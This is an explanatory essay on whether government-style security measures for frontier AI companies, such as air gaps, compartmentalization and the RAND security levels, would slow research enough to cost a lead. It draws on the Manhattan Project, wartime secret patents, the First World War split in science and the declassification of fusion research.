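# Does classified-grade security slow AI research enough to lose a lead?

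## What classified-grade security is and how it could cost a lead

Classified-grade security is the kind of protection governments use for secrets, whether or not the work is formally classified. It isolates computer networks, restricts what each person knows, allows only approved tools and limits contact with outsiders. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have worked this way for decades. More recently, security researchers have designed versions for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because hostile states have strong reasons to steal those systems.

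Classified-grade security slows research. Suppose one company is a year ahead of its nearest competitor. To keep out a foreign intelligence service, it moves its researchers onto a network with no internet connection, limits what each of them may know and takes away much of their usual software. The competitor does none of this and keeps its pace. It eventually catches up through its own work, even though nobody has stolen anything from the first company. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers on the AI systems that companies keep in-house, warns that isolated networks could slow development and put off talented recruits, and that companies with weaker security "might reach transformative capabilities first".

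A company without this protection can also lose its lead through theft. A state that stole a leading model could "erase potentially years of technological advantage", according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. The question is therefore whether a company would lose more of its lead through theft or through slower research. A *lead* here is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A *hardened project* is a research project that works under classified-grade security.

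### What there is to steal

The most obvious target is a trained model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever copies them can run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they are the product of all the expensive parts of building an AI system, which are the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. By the estimate RAND used at the time, a thief could have run a stolen copy for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But weights fill terabytes of storage, so a company can protect them by keeping them on a few guarded servers and watching for large transfers.

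*Algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, includes in this category new model designs, training recipes, methods for improving a model after its main training and tricks for running it faster. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Some of the most valuable insights are small, and participants in the workshop behind the report said that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

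A thief who copies a weight file gets one working model at once, without doing any research. Someone who steals an insight still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model with it, but can then use it in every later model. Because insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, guarding them means regulating how people talk and work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when protecting insights than when protecting weights.

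It is hard to know how often such thefts happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a top model of its time. In 2023, according to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. The public record deserves limited trust, though, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

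### The five security levels

RAND sorts defenses by the attacker they should stop, from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). The table gives each attacker's size as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Duration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
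| SL3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

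The last two attackers are more capable than their budgets and headcounts suggest, because they also have a state's legal protection and its ability to intercept communications. The strongest cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is designed to stop, so a company could face one without being anyone's top priority.

RAND claims less for SL5 than for the other levels. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations listed for that level, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those listed for SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to achieve it. SL5 is so difficult because it requires, among other things, protection equivalent to what the US government demands for Top Secret intelligence held in restricted compartments. Except for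 production use, the weights must stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Security also takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device even to diagnose a critical fault.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether these are the right measures. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation that had top priority. If they are right, a heavily secured project slows its research and may still have its secrets stolen.

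The burden on researchers rises unevenly from level to level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who define five parallel levels for insights, judge that the lowest two impose little burden and that level 3 brings noticeable constraints. Levels 4 and 5 would reshape how an organization operates, and at those levels a company's security starts to resemble a government's. A company can mix the scales, using level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, for example, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. By comparison, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model in 2025 as aligned with SL2, according to AI Frontiers.

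### Where the time goes

An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. To look up an error message, a programmer working behind an air gap has to walk to a connected machine and type the message out by hand, instead of pasting it into a search engine. If the fix is a piece of software, she has to wait until somebody has inspected it and carried it to the protected system.

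*Compartmentalization* means letting each person learn only what their task requires. One team may spend a month on a problem that a team down the corridor has already solved, because neither is allowed to discuss it with the other.

Under *restricted tooling*, researchers may use only approved software, devices and AI assistants. A researcher who relies on a coding assistant that runs on another company's servers has to give it up or wait for a version that runs inside the building. The better such assistants become, the more this rule slows research.

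Then there is reduced collaboration with outsiders. A researcher who is stuck can no longer ring her former supervisor and describe the problem.

### A lasting slowdown and a one-time delay

Working under these rules takes extra time, and so does adopting them. The *slowdown* is the lasting fraction by which security lowers a project's rate of progress. The *transition cost* is the one-time delay, in months, while a project moves to stricter security. For example, a laboratory that moves into a guarded building loses some weeks to the move. If every visitor and every file then needs a signature, it also loses part of each week for as long as it stays there. In a long enough race, even a modest slowdown can therefore cause more delay than the move.

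Preparation can reduce how much the transition slows research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from the leading AI companies. The group wants those companies to have SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The six-month target does not specify how much research would stop during the switch.

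Some of the preparation takes much longer than that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a coordinated effort could make a few improvements fairly quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. Thiergart and colleagues begin with the items that a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and specialized chips. A company that starts early can continue research in its old offices while the new ones are built, but one that waits for an emergency may have to choose between stopping work and working unprotected.

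### A lead over whom

Classified-grade security mainly protects a company's lead over foreign rivals, because the feared thief is a foreign state and few domestic competitors have anything like an intelligence service. But slower research shortens the company's lead over every competitor, and the one that overtakes it may be domestic.

The effect on a company's lead therefore depends heavily on which competitors also tighten security. If a government put all its AI companies under the same rules at once, their order might change little, though all of them would lose ground to foreign competitors without such rules. A company that tightens security alone also loses ground to domestic competitors. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, acknowledges in a proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that investing heavily in security puts a company at a competitive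 disadvantage unless the other market leaders follow.

### How heavy the price is: the main positions

The most pessimistic view is that security strong enough to stop a state's top-priority operation would come close to shutting a project down. People who hold this view expect companies to refuse such security once they learn what it requires, and to adopt much weaker measures under the same name. They think a company that did accept the full measures would lose its lead to a competitor that had not, so effort is better spent on limiting the harm after a theft.

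Others also expect strict security to slow research a lot, and by more than people in AI assume. They think safety research may suffer most, because so much of it needs wide access to the newest models. But they think a company whose technology could cause extreme harm owes the world at least this much protection, and that the delay is minimal compared with such harm. They also see value in protection that falls short of SL5, because fewer parties end up with the model if only the strongest states can break in.

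Nevo emphasizes preparing in advance. The IFP proposal calls for the US government to develop the means for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. The program would include methods for auditing and hardening software, tamper-resistant hardware, better staff screening, and small pilot data centers that run finished models before anyone builds a full-scale facility. Nevo argues that having this option does not in itself slow AI progress. The preparation takes little research time, but the full-scale facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. The argument also addresses only the delay from moving to SL5. Once a company switches SL5 on, its researchers still have to work with the air gap and the compartments, unless the years of preparation have produced tools that make both easier to work with.

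People holding these positions disagree less about the facts than the positions might suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for a workshop in May 2025. Those who pressed for strong security generally did not deny its heavy burdens, nor did those who stressed the burdens generally deny the need for it. They disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the disruption in a particular organization. However, most of the group came from security work of some kind and only one had expertise in AI research, so the group knew more about attacks than about lost research time.

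## Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, is the best-known case of urgent research under compartmentalization. Some of its scientists complained that the rules delayed their work by months, and one estimated the delay at a year and a half. Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb anyway, so the case is relevant to losing a lead through both slow research and theft.

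### Groves's rule

Leslie Groves, the Army general who ran the project from September 1942, compartmentalized all of it. He wrote in his memoir that each member understood "his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more" (extracts in Isegoria, *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood*, 2025). According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The distances between the sites reinforced this separation. Physicists in Chicago designed reactors to make plutonium, factories in Tennessee separated uranium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

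Groves had several reasons for this secrecy. President Roosevelt had demanded "absolute secrecy" in March 1942, and the historian Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence. Groves also believed that an enemy could learn a great deal from scraps of information. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes his fear of stray phrases, names and places, and Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) records that in his memoir he called piecing together published fragments a prime source for every intelligence service. Anyone who believes this will restrict harmless-looking facts along with the important ones. Wellerstein notes that the project's leaders also wanted secrecy because they feared Congress, which could cut their money or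 force a public debate.

Compartmentalization began before Groves took command. The National Defense Research Committee, which took over uranium research in June 1940, adopted the Army's and Navy's security regulations that year, and these required compartmentalization. The largest loss that anyone has blamed on the practice also came before Groves, in 1940 and 1941.

### One large compartment at Los Alamos

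If Los Alamos had followed Groves's rule strictly, a physicist calculating how the bomb would explode might never have spoken to the chemist purifying its metal. Scientists rebelled against the rule, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, insisted that they could not solve the hardest problems without weekly colloquia and other exchanges. His memo of June 21, 1943, set out what Wellerstein describes as a middle ground between the total exchange most scientists preferred and Groves's compartments. Scientists with a white badge, which most technicians and machinists did not have, could attend the colloquium and hear how the whole effort was going.

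Groves could accept open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos partly because of the laboratory's location. Its founders had chosen an isolated site because they thought universities, where most earlier fission research had taken place, were too hard to control. Guards controlled the gates and censors read the mail. The scientists could speak freely only "inside the fence", in the Nuclear Museum's phrase, so Los Alamos worked as a single large compartment.

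Letting groups at Los Alamos know about each other's work probably helped in the summer of 1944. Measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the planned gun-type bomb, which fired one piece of metal into another. Oppenheimer quickly reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a method that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Theorists, explosives specialists and metallurgists now depended on one another's results from week to week. This would have been much harder if each group had known only its own task, although that can't be confirmed because the laboratory never worked that way.

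### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on nuclear chain reactions before the government took an interest in them, made the most specific claim about how much compartmentalization slowed the Manhattan Project. On December 10, 1945, he told a Senate committee that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months. Anthony Leviero's New York Times article on the hearing, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, reported both the figure and Szilard's reasoning. When a senator pressed him on the delay, Szilard answered that the bomb could have been ready around the spring of 1944, "according to my best guess". Spring 1944 is 14 to 17 months before the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, so his two answers do not quite agree.

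The argument rests on one missed idea, that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb of small weight. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that is hard to separate from the common form. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission at Columbia University, and Harold Urey was studying separation there. From that autumn, security rules prohibited the two groups from discussing their work freely. Szilard's group had made the relevant nuclear measurements and Urey's knew about separation, but nobody combined this knowledge to reach the idea.

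Physicists in Britain, including Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked without compartmentalization rules between them and recognized that a uranium bomb was feasible. Their government told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard told senators that if Americans had reached the same conclusion in the fall of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

Szilard had made a longer list in February 1944, while the outcome was still uncertain. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) sets out the complaints he prepared for Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. The table lists the losses Szilard blamed on compartmentalization.

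| Who lacked the information | What Szilard said it cost |
|---|---|
| The fission and separation groups at Columbia | Americans failed to see that a small uranium bomb was possible |
| Szilard, who did not know that Urey's project had uranium tetrafluoride | A cheaper way to make uranium metal had to wait from 1941 until mid-1942 |
| Edward Teller, a physicist without clearance in early 1942 | Theoretical work on a way of setting off the bomb started late |
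| Szilard and Teller, who could not discuss the work together | Six months passed before anyone saw how pure plutonium had to be |
| Key managers at the manufacturer Westinghouse | Work on centrifuges for separating uranium slowed down |

Szilard also described how compartmentalization led to bad answers. In what Chicago's scientists called the "question-answer" game, an outside group would send them one isolated question, such as how far apart to place reactors for safety. Because the scientists didn't know the costs, they would make the most pessimistic assumptions and say ten miles. The builders would then have to lay long roads and railways. Szilard wrote that if the scientists had seen the whole problem, they would have weighed safety against time and materials and given a very different answer. In this example, the delay occurs during construction, where few people would trace it to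 a security rule.

Secrecy also limited which companies could help. Urey's group had a process for making heavy water, which is useful in reactors. They thought it would need only a third or a quarter as much coal as the process chosen by the chemical company du Pont. They asked to discuss it with another firm, but the government refused, reportedly to preserve secrecy by keeping other firms out of the field.

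Szilard's figure has serious weaknesses, though. Most of the delay he described dates from before Groves took over, when the American effort was small. By his own account, it was also underfunded until December 1941. An American who had seen in 1940 that a small bomb was possible would still have had to persuade the government to pay for the factories. Freer discussion also might not have produced the idea at Columbia. The physicist Mark Oliphant, visiting from Britain in 1941, found Fermi interested in whether a reactor would work but not at all in bombs.

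Much of the delay Szilard complained of had causes other than compartmentalization. He counted four months lost because the Army hired an engineering firm that could not do the job, and five because a committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. Szilard thought these mistakes came from the same distrust of scientists that led to compartmentalization. He may be right, but a project could end compartmentalization and still make such mistakes.

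His forecasts from the same memo also turned out badly. He gave the main uranium separation plant and the large plutonium reactors about an even chance of working, and both worked. He would not have been too surprised if the first bombs used in the war had been German ones made with centrifuges. These errors don't refute his account of what he and Urey failed to tell each other, which he knew at first hand. But they give reason to doubt his figure of 18 months, which depends on a guess about how fast a different project would have gone.

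Szilard was also not a neutral witness. Groves disliked him instantly and at worst suspected him of being an enemy agent, according to *Leo Szilard*, a page from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. In an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum, Groves agreed with a colleague's warning that Szilard wanted the scientists to run the project. Szilard testified during a political fight over who should control atomic energy after the war. Groves had spoken in favor of a bill to give a government commission sweeping powers, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*, and Szilard worked to defeat it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the hearing, had a transcript sent to Groves in case he wanted to reply.

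If the 18-month estimate is nevertheless right, the work done in the 58 months from October 1940 to August 1945 would have taken 40 months without compartmentalization. Spread evenly over the period, that is a slowdown of about 31 percent. But Szilard's main example is a single missed idea, which could cause a one-time delay of a year, so it would be a mistake to assume that compartmentalization would usually slow other projects by 31 percent.

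### A resignation and a faster computing group

The American physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos over security in 1943 after about six weeks. Oppenheimer had discussed the work with Arthur Compton, director of the Chicago laboratory, and Groves objected even though both men led major parts of the project. According to the article *Edward Condon* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Condon wrote in his resignation letter that the security measures worried him so much that he would become depressed and ineffective. He thought he could do more for the war at Westinghouse, his employer.

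Edward Condon, a senior physicist, left Los Alamos but soon returned to the country's uranium work. The American Institute of Physics's summary of its interview with him, *Edward Condon*, says that from August 1943 he headed the theoretical section of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory, which was developing an electromagnetic method of separating uranium. His resignation letter is good evidence that strict security can drive away able people, but it cannot show how many others stayed and worked less well.

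Szilard blamed the compartmentalization rules for low morale at the Chicago laboratory. He wrote that one could chart morale there by counting the office lights still burning after dinner, and that by early 1944 the lights were out. But by then reactor design had largely passed to du Pont, and the government had cancelled the laboratory's heavy-water reactor in August 1943. The offices might have been dark simply because the laboratory had less work to do.

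Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, described the effect of relaxing compartmentalization in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The laboratory used punched-card machines to calculate how an implosion would develop, and young soldiers with technical training ran them. Nobody had told the soldiers what the calculations were for. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to explain, and the soldiers began to work at night without supervision and to invent better procedures. Feynman recalled that the group had finished three problems in the nine months before his explanation and nine in the three months after it.

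That is a ninefold increase in the monthly rate. However, Feynman had also replaced the group's previous manager, and the group had started to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colors. The group presumably spent some of the slow months learning to use the equipment. Feynman credited the explanation with inspiring many of the improvements, so it may be impossible to separate its effect from that of the new methods. He was also telling the story as an anecdote thirty years later, so the details may not be exact. The soldiers' ignorance clearly held the work back, but the ninefold figure shouldn't be read as a measure of how much compartmentalization slowed it.

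### The Navy's uranium process

One delay occurred because knowledge did not pass between two organizations. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the US Navy, had developed a way to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion. He put a liquid uranium compound into the narrow gap between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, drifted toward the hot surface and rose, so the liquid at the top became slightly richer in that useful isotope.

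The Navy's work on thermal diffusion ran separately from the Army's project, and the two exchanged little. Oppenheimer did not learn enough about Abelson's progress to see a use for it until the spring of 1944. Thermal diffusion could not make bomb material at a reasonable cost, but it could slightly enrich uranium before the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee enriched it further. Groves approved a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, that summer, and parts of it were running within months. It raised the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 percent to a little under 0.9 percent.

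The usual estimate is that S-50 brought the uranium bomb forward by about a week. Groves wrote in his memoir that he would have built the plant earlier and larger if he had appreciated what the process could do. An earlier S-50 could have saved three months at most. Uranium that is richer by about a fifth raises the electromagnetic plant's output by about a fifth, so if S-50 had supplied that plant throughout its roughly 18 months of operation before Hiroshima, the same amount of bomb material would have taken about 15 months. The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, used plutonium, so an earlier S-50 would not have changed its date.

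Compartmentalization is only part of the explanation, because Groves had known about the Navy's work since the autumn of 1942. Reviewers had judged thermal diffusion inadequate as a complete method of producing bomb uranium, but nobody had asked whether it would help as a first step for another plant. People who knew both processes well would have been more likely to ask, which is essentially Szilard's complaint about Columbia. But the senior officials who had access to both programs also missed the combination.

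### Groves's reply

Groves argued in his memoir that his rule had greatly improved efficiency, because people stuck to their knitting (his phrase) and did not spend the project's time satisfying their own curiosity. He was also thinking of more than the laboratories. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves considered the scientists' contribution crucial, but only one of many critical components. Most of the project's workers, who numbered over 100,000 at the peak, built and ran factories, where an electrician, for example, could wire a building without knowing how a bomb worked.

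Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, told a story that supports this. Young women with no training in physics operated the electromagnetic separators in Tennessee, watching dials and turning knobs to keep the readings steady. Nichols told Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the machines, that these women were producing more than Lawrence's own scientists. The two groups held a contest, and the scientists lost because they kept stopping to investigate every small fluctuation. Nichols was on Groves's side and Feynman enjoyed annoying the security officers, so both men's anecdotes may be slanted.

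The two stories are compatible. The women had to follow a settled procedure on machines that already worked, and curiosity only interrupted production. Feynman's soldiers were doing calculations that nobody had yet organized well, so letting them think about the procedure could help a lot. Compartmentalization therefore does more harm where the method is still unsettled, as it is in most research. But open discussion does carry the risk Groves described. At Los Alamos, Teller became so absorbed in the idea of a hydrogen bomb that he neglected the implosion calculations his superiors wanted, and others had to take them over.

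This evidence doesn't show how long the project would have taken under looser rules. Nobody built a bomb at similar speed and scale without compartments, so any estimate of the total delay relies on a hypothetical project. The British group is the closest comparison, and it reached the decisive conclusion first, but it was a few physicists working on theory, with no factories to run at that point.

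### What happened to the lead

The project's leaders feared Germany most, but it was nowhere near a bomb. The German program had foundered by mid-1942 and never got beyond the laboratory stage, according to *The Manhattan Project*, but American intelligence learned this only late in the war. Any delay caused by compartmentalization therefore did not lose the United States a meaningful lead over Germany, though it may have prolonged the war if Szilard was right that the bomb could have been ready in 1944. Groves could not have known in 1942 that he had time to spare, and a leader who overestimates a rival will tend to worry too much about both theft and delay.

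The Soviet Union, which turned out to be the real follower, tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over 49 months after Trinity. It was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had described to the Soviets in detail. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, had independently told them about implosion.

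Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a saving of about one and a half to three years. In 1951 a US congressional committee estimated the gain at 18 months or more. Those who favor lower figures point to the shortage of uranium. Soviet engineers had to find the ore, build a reactor and extract the plutonium, and stolen drawings were no substitute for that work. If the plutonium was going to be ready in 1949 anyway, having the bomb's design years earlier would not have advanced the test by much.

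Some of the project's secrets were also public by then. The US government published a technical and administrative history of the project, the Smyth Report, within days of Hiroshima, and the bombings had already shown that a bomb would work. In December 1945, according to a news item printed beside Leviero's article, a conference of scientists in Denver predicted that other nations would have a bomb within three to five years whatever the United States kept secret. The Soviet Union tested one less than four years later, though spies had helped it.

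If espionage advanced the Soviet bomb by one to two years, the Soviet test would have come 61 to 73 months after Trinity without it, so espionage removed between a fifth and a third of the lead the United States would otherwise have had. Szilard estimated that compartmentalization delayed the American bomb by 18 months. If both estimates are right, that delay was about as long as the time the Soviets gained from espionage.

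However, the two delays may have affected the lead differently. Stalin made the bomb an urgent national priority only after Hiroshima. An American bomb in early 1944 might have prompted him to do so earlier, although the war with Germany would have left him fewer resources for it. In that case, finishing 18 months sooner would have extended the American lead by less than 18 months.

Whether the compartments were worth it also depends on how much more the Soviets would have stolen without them. David Greenglass, a machinist who made parts for the implosion work at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union but knew little of the theory. He supplied crude sketches that were worth far less than what Fuchs provided, which suggests that limiting what people know limits what they can betray.

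Compartmentalization did not protect the project from Fuchs. In February 1944 Szilard had assured himself that no scientist had ever betrayed the government he worked for in wartime. By then Fuchs had been doing so for more than two years, and he had begun in Peierls's group, one of the groups Szilard admired for talking freely. The openness of Los Alamos let Fuchs hear about other groups' work, but he worked on the theory of implosion himself and would have needed to know much of what he gave away even under the strictest version of Groves's rule. Only better screening of the people inside the compartment could have kept that information from him.

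## Secret patents, classified fusion and the 1970 argument for openness

The Manhattan Project's staff included most of the world's experts in nuclear physics, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of a handbook on classifying Energy Department information. The project therefore lost less by shutting out other scientists than most secret projects would. In a field with thousands of researchers, a secret project will exclude most of the relevant experts.

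Secrecy shuts out criticism from outsiders. In 1912 and 1913 the British Navy chose a system for aiming its warships' guns, and it kept both the candidates and the selection secret. Partly for that reason, the chapter argues, it picked an inferior system and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Secrecy rules also stop the calls that engineers sometimes make to competing firms when they are stuck on a small problem. The engineer who answers will usually help if he expects a favor in return and the information isn't crucial to his employer's advantage.

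These examples do not show how much research slows down. Economists have tried to measure that in two cases where secrecy or war cut off thousands of researchers at about the same time.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention without permission, and could often sell it only to the government. Anyone who broke an order risked prison, and there was no appeal. Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications. Any one agency could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. A wartime official wrote that the natural tendency was to play it safe.

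The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, as the economist Daniel Gross reports in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). Between 1942 and 1944, they covered a quarter to a third of applications in computing and communications, a category that included radar. On November 30, 1945, the government lifted nearly all the orders, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his analysis.

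Gross compared inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods, because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy and a direct comparison with public patents would have been misleading. Most of the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret patents and others in the same technical class, then examined how it changed between 1940 and 1945. The same test showed no such change for 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret, so secrecy itself probably caused the pattern.

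Longer secrecy reduced later work by other people. Among patent holders without a government research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer, after allowing for the trend in similar patents. Another of Gross's estimates is that the 1945 filings received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patent examiners added most citations in this period, so a citation means that a later invention was closely related, whether or not its inventor had read the earlier patent. The difference was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented one generation of follow-on inventions, but the ideas were not permanently forgotten.

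The inventors' own work may have suffered less. Gross found no sign that longer secrecy made patent holders less likely to build on their own secret inventions. He measured this by how often they cited their own patents, but there was only about one such citation for every sixteen by others, so he could have missed a modest fall. He also detected no effect of secrecy on the patents of contractors who worked for the government's wartime research office. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. If that explains the result, secrecy did little measurable harm where inventors could still talk to the outsiders who mattered most to their work.

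The orders also kept products off the market. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents and searched for them in the product catalogs of du Pont, which had received more secrecy orders than any other chemical company. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

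Some firms abandoned the affected fields. Among firms without research contracts, those whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret, rather than almost none, became about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the five years after the war. Part of the effect lasted until 1960. This estimate is a poor guide to how an AI company would respond to strict security, because the secrecy orders took away a firm's market as well as its outside contacts. Firms have good reason to leave a field if they can't sell their inventions, but an AI project with classified-grade security could still sell access to its models.

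Secrecy caused these losses, but it did keep the inventions out of print. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books did not jump until 1945. His method tracks only published text, so it can't show whether German or Soviet intelligence learned of the inventions earlier. The total loss to American invention is also unclear. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so Gross thinks the overall loss may have been limited.

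### Scientists cut off in 1914

While secrecy orders kept American inventions from getting out, the First World War limited scientists' access to foreign research, so it offers a test of how much they depend on other people's newest results. In 1914 the scientific world split into an Allied camp around Britain and France, which the United States later joined, and a Central camp around Germany. Journals from the other side arrived late, and organizers canceled international conferences or invited only one camp. Allied scientists continued the split well after the fighting ended by boycotting their Central colleagues.

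Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, combined worldwide lists of university scientists with the articles in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. They estimate that the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 percent. Scientists probably didn't know about the newer work. If they had refused to cite the enemy out of patriotism, citations to the enemy's prewar research would have fallen in the same way, and they did not.

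To estimate the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared different fields in the same country. American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists had relied on leading research at home. After 1914 the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. A wartime disruption that hit both groups equally would not produce this gap. The general result also held when the economists left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. Scientists who had relied on foreign research were also no more likely than others to die in the war.

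Among scientists cut off from foreign research, those whose output had been above the median lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as those below it. Scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 percent. The scientists who were cut off also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

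A hardened project would suffer a loss this large only if it gave up a comparable share of the world's best research. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Researchers behind an air gap can still read what the rest of the world publishes, but they find it harder to ask authors about details missing from their papers. The loss therefore depends on how much the other leading laboratories are willing to reveal, and it is smaller if they already keep their best methods secret.

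Scientists in both camps lost access to the other side's work. The 30 percent estimate compares more dependent researchers with less dependent ones, not one camp with the other, so it also doesn't measure a change in either camp's lead.

### Fusion research comes into the open

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, releases the energy of a hydrogen bomb. In 1951 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each launched an official program to generate electricity from controlled fusion. All three kept the work secret. The American program, Project Sherwood, had teams at Princeton, Los Alamos, Livermore and Oak Ridge.

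Officials kept fusion research secret partly because a fusion machine would give off neutrons, which could turn ordinary uranium into bomb material. By the late 1950s they no longer thought this danger great enough to justify classification, according to the Sherwood Fusion Theory Conference's *Sherwood's roots*. Practical fusion had turned out to be much further away than optimists had predicted.

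*The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) traces how the secrecy ended in steps. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic energy institute, visited the British laboratory at Harwell and gave an unexpectedly open talk about Soviet fusion research. That August, leading Soviet, American and British researchers met at a conference in Stockholm. On August 30, 1958, just before a United Nations conference in Geneva, the United States and Britain announced that they were declassifying their programs completely. The Soviet Union then opened its own program.

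Richard Post, who led a fusion group at Livermore, gave a scientific reason for the change. He recalled in the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* that people had recognized that the problem would be long and difficult, and "that all would benefit from a free flow of ...". Officials at the time also expected declassification to make it easier to generate useful power, according to *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

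Curli puts more stress on politics. The Soviet leaders wanted to show that they could live peacefully with the West, and all three governments wanted prestige. Felice Ippolito, an Italian official at Geneva, noticed that the Soviet delegates were very open about fusion but guarded about every other nuclear subject. He thought this was probably because fusion was still at a "university stage", with industrial uses far off. The three governments opened the field when they had little to lose, so the case is weak evidence about opening a field close to a decisive result.

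Outside criticism did prove useful in one case. In January 1958 British researchers announced a breakthrough with ZETA, their large fusion machine at Harwell. Other scientists doubted it immediately, and within months it was clear that the team had misread its results. Scientists in a secret program might have believed the result for longer. But the decisive measurements came from another physicist at Harwell, so a secret laboratory with good internal critics might also have caught the mistake.

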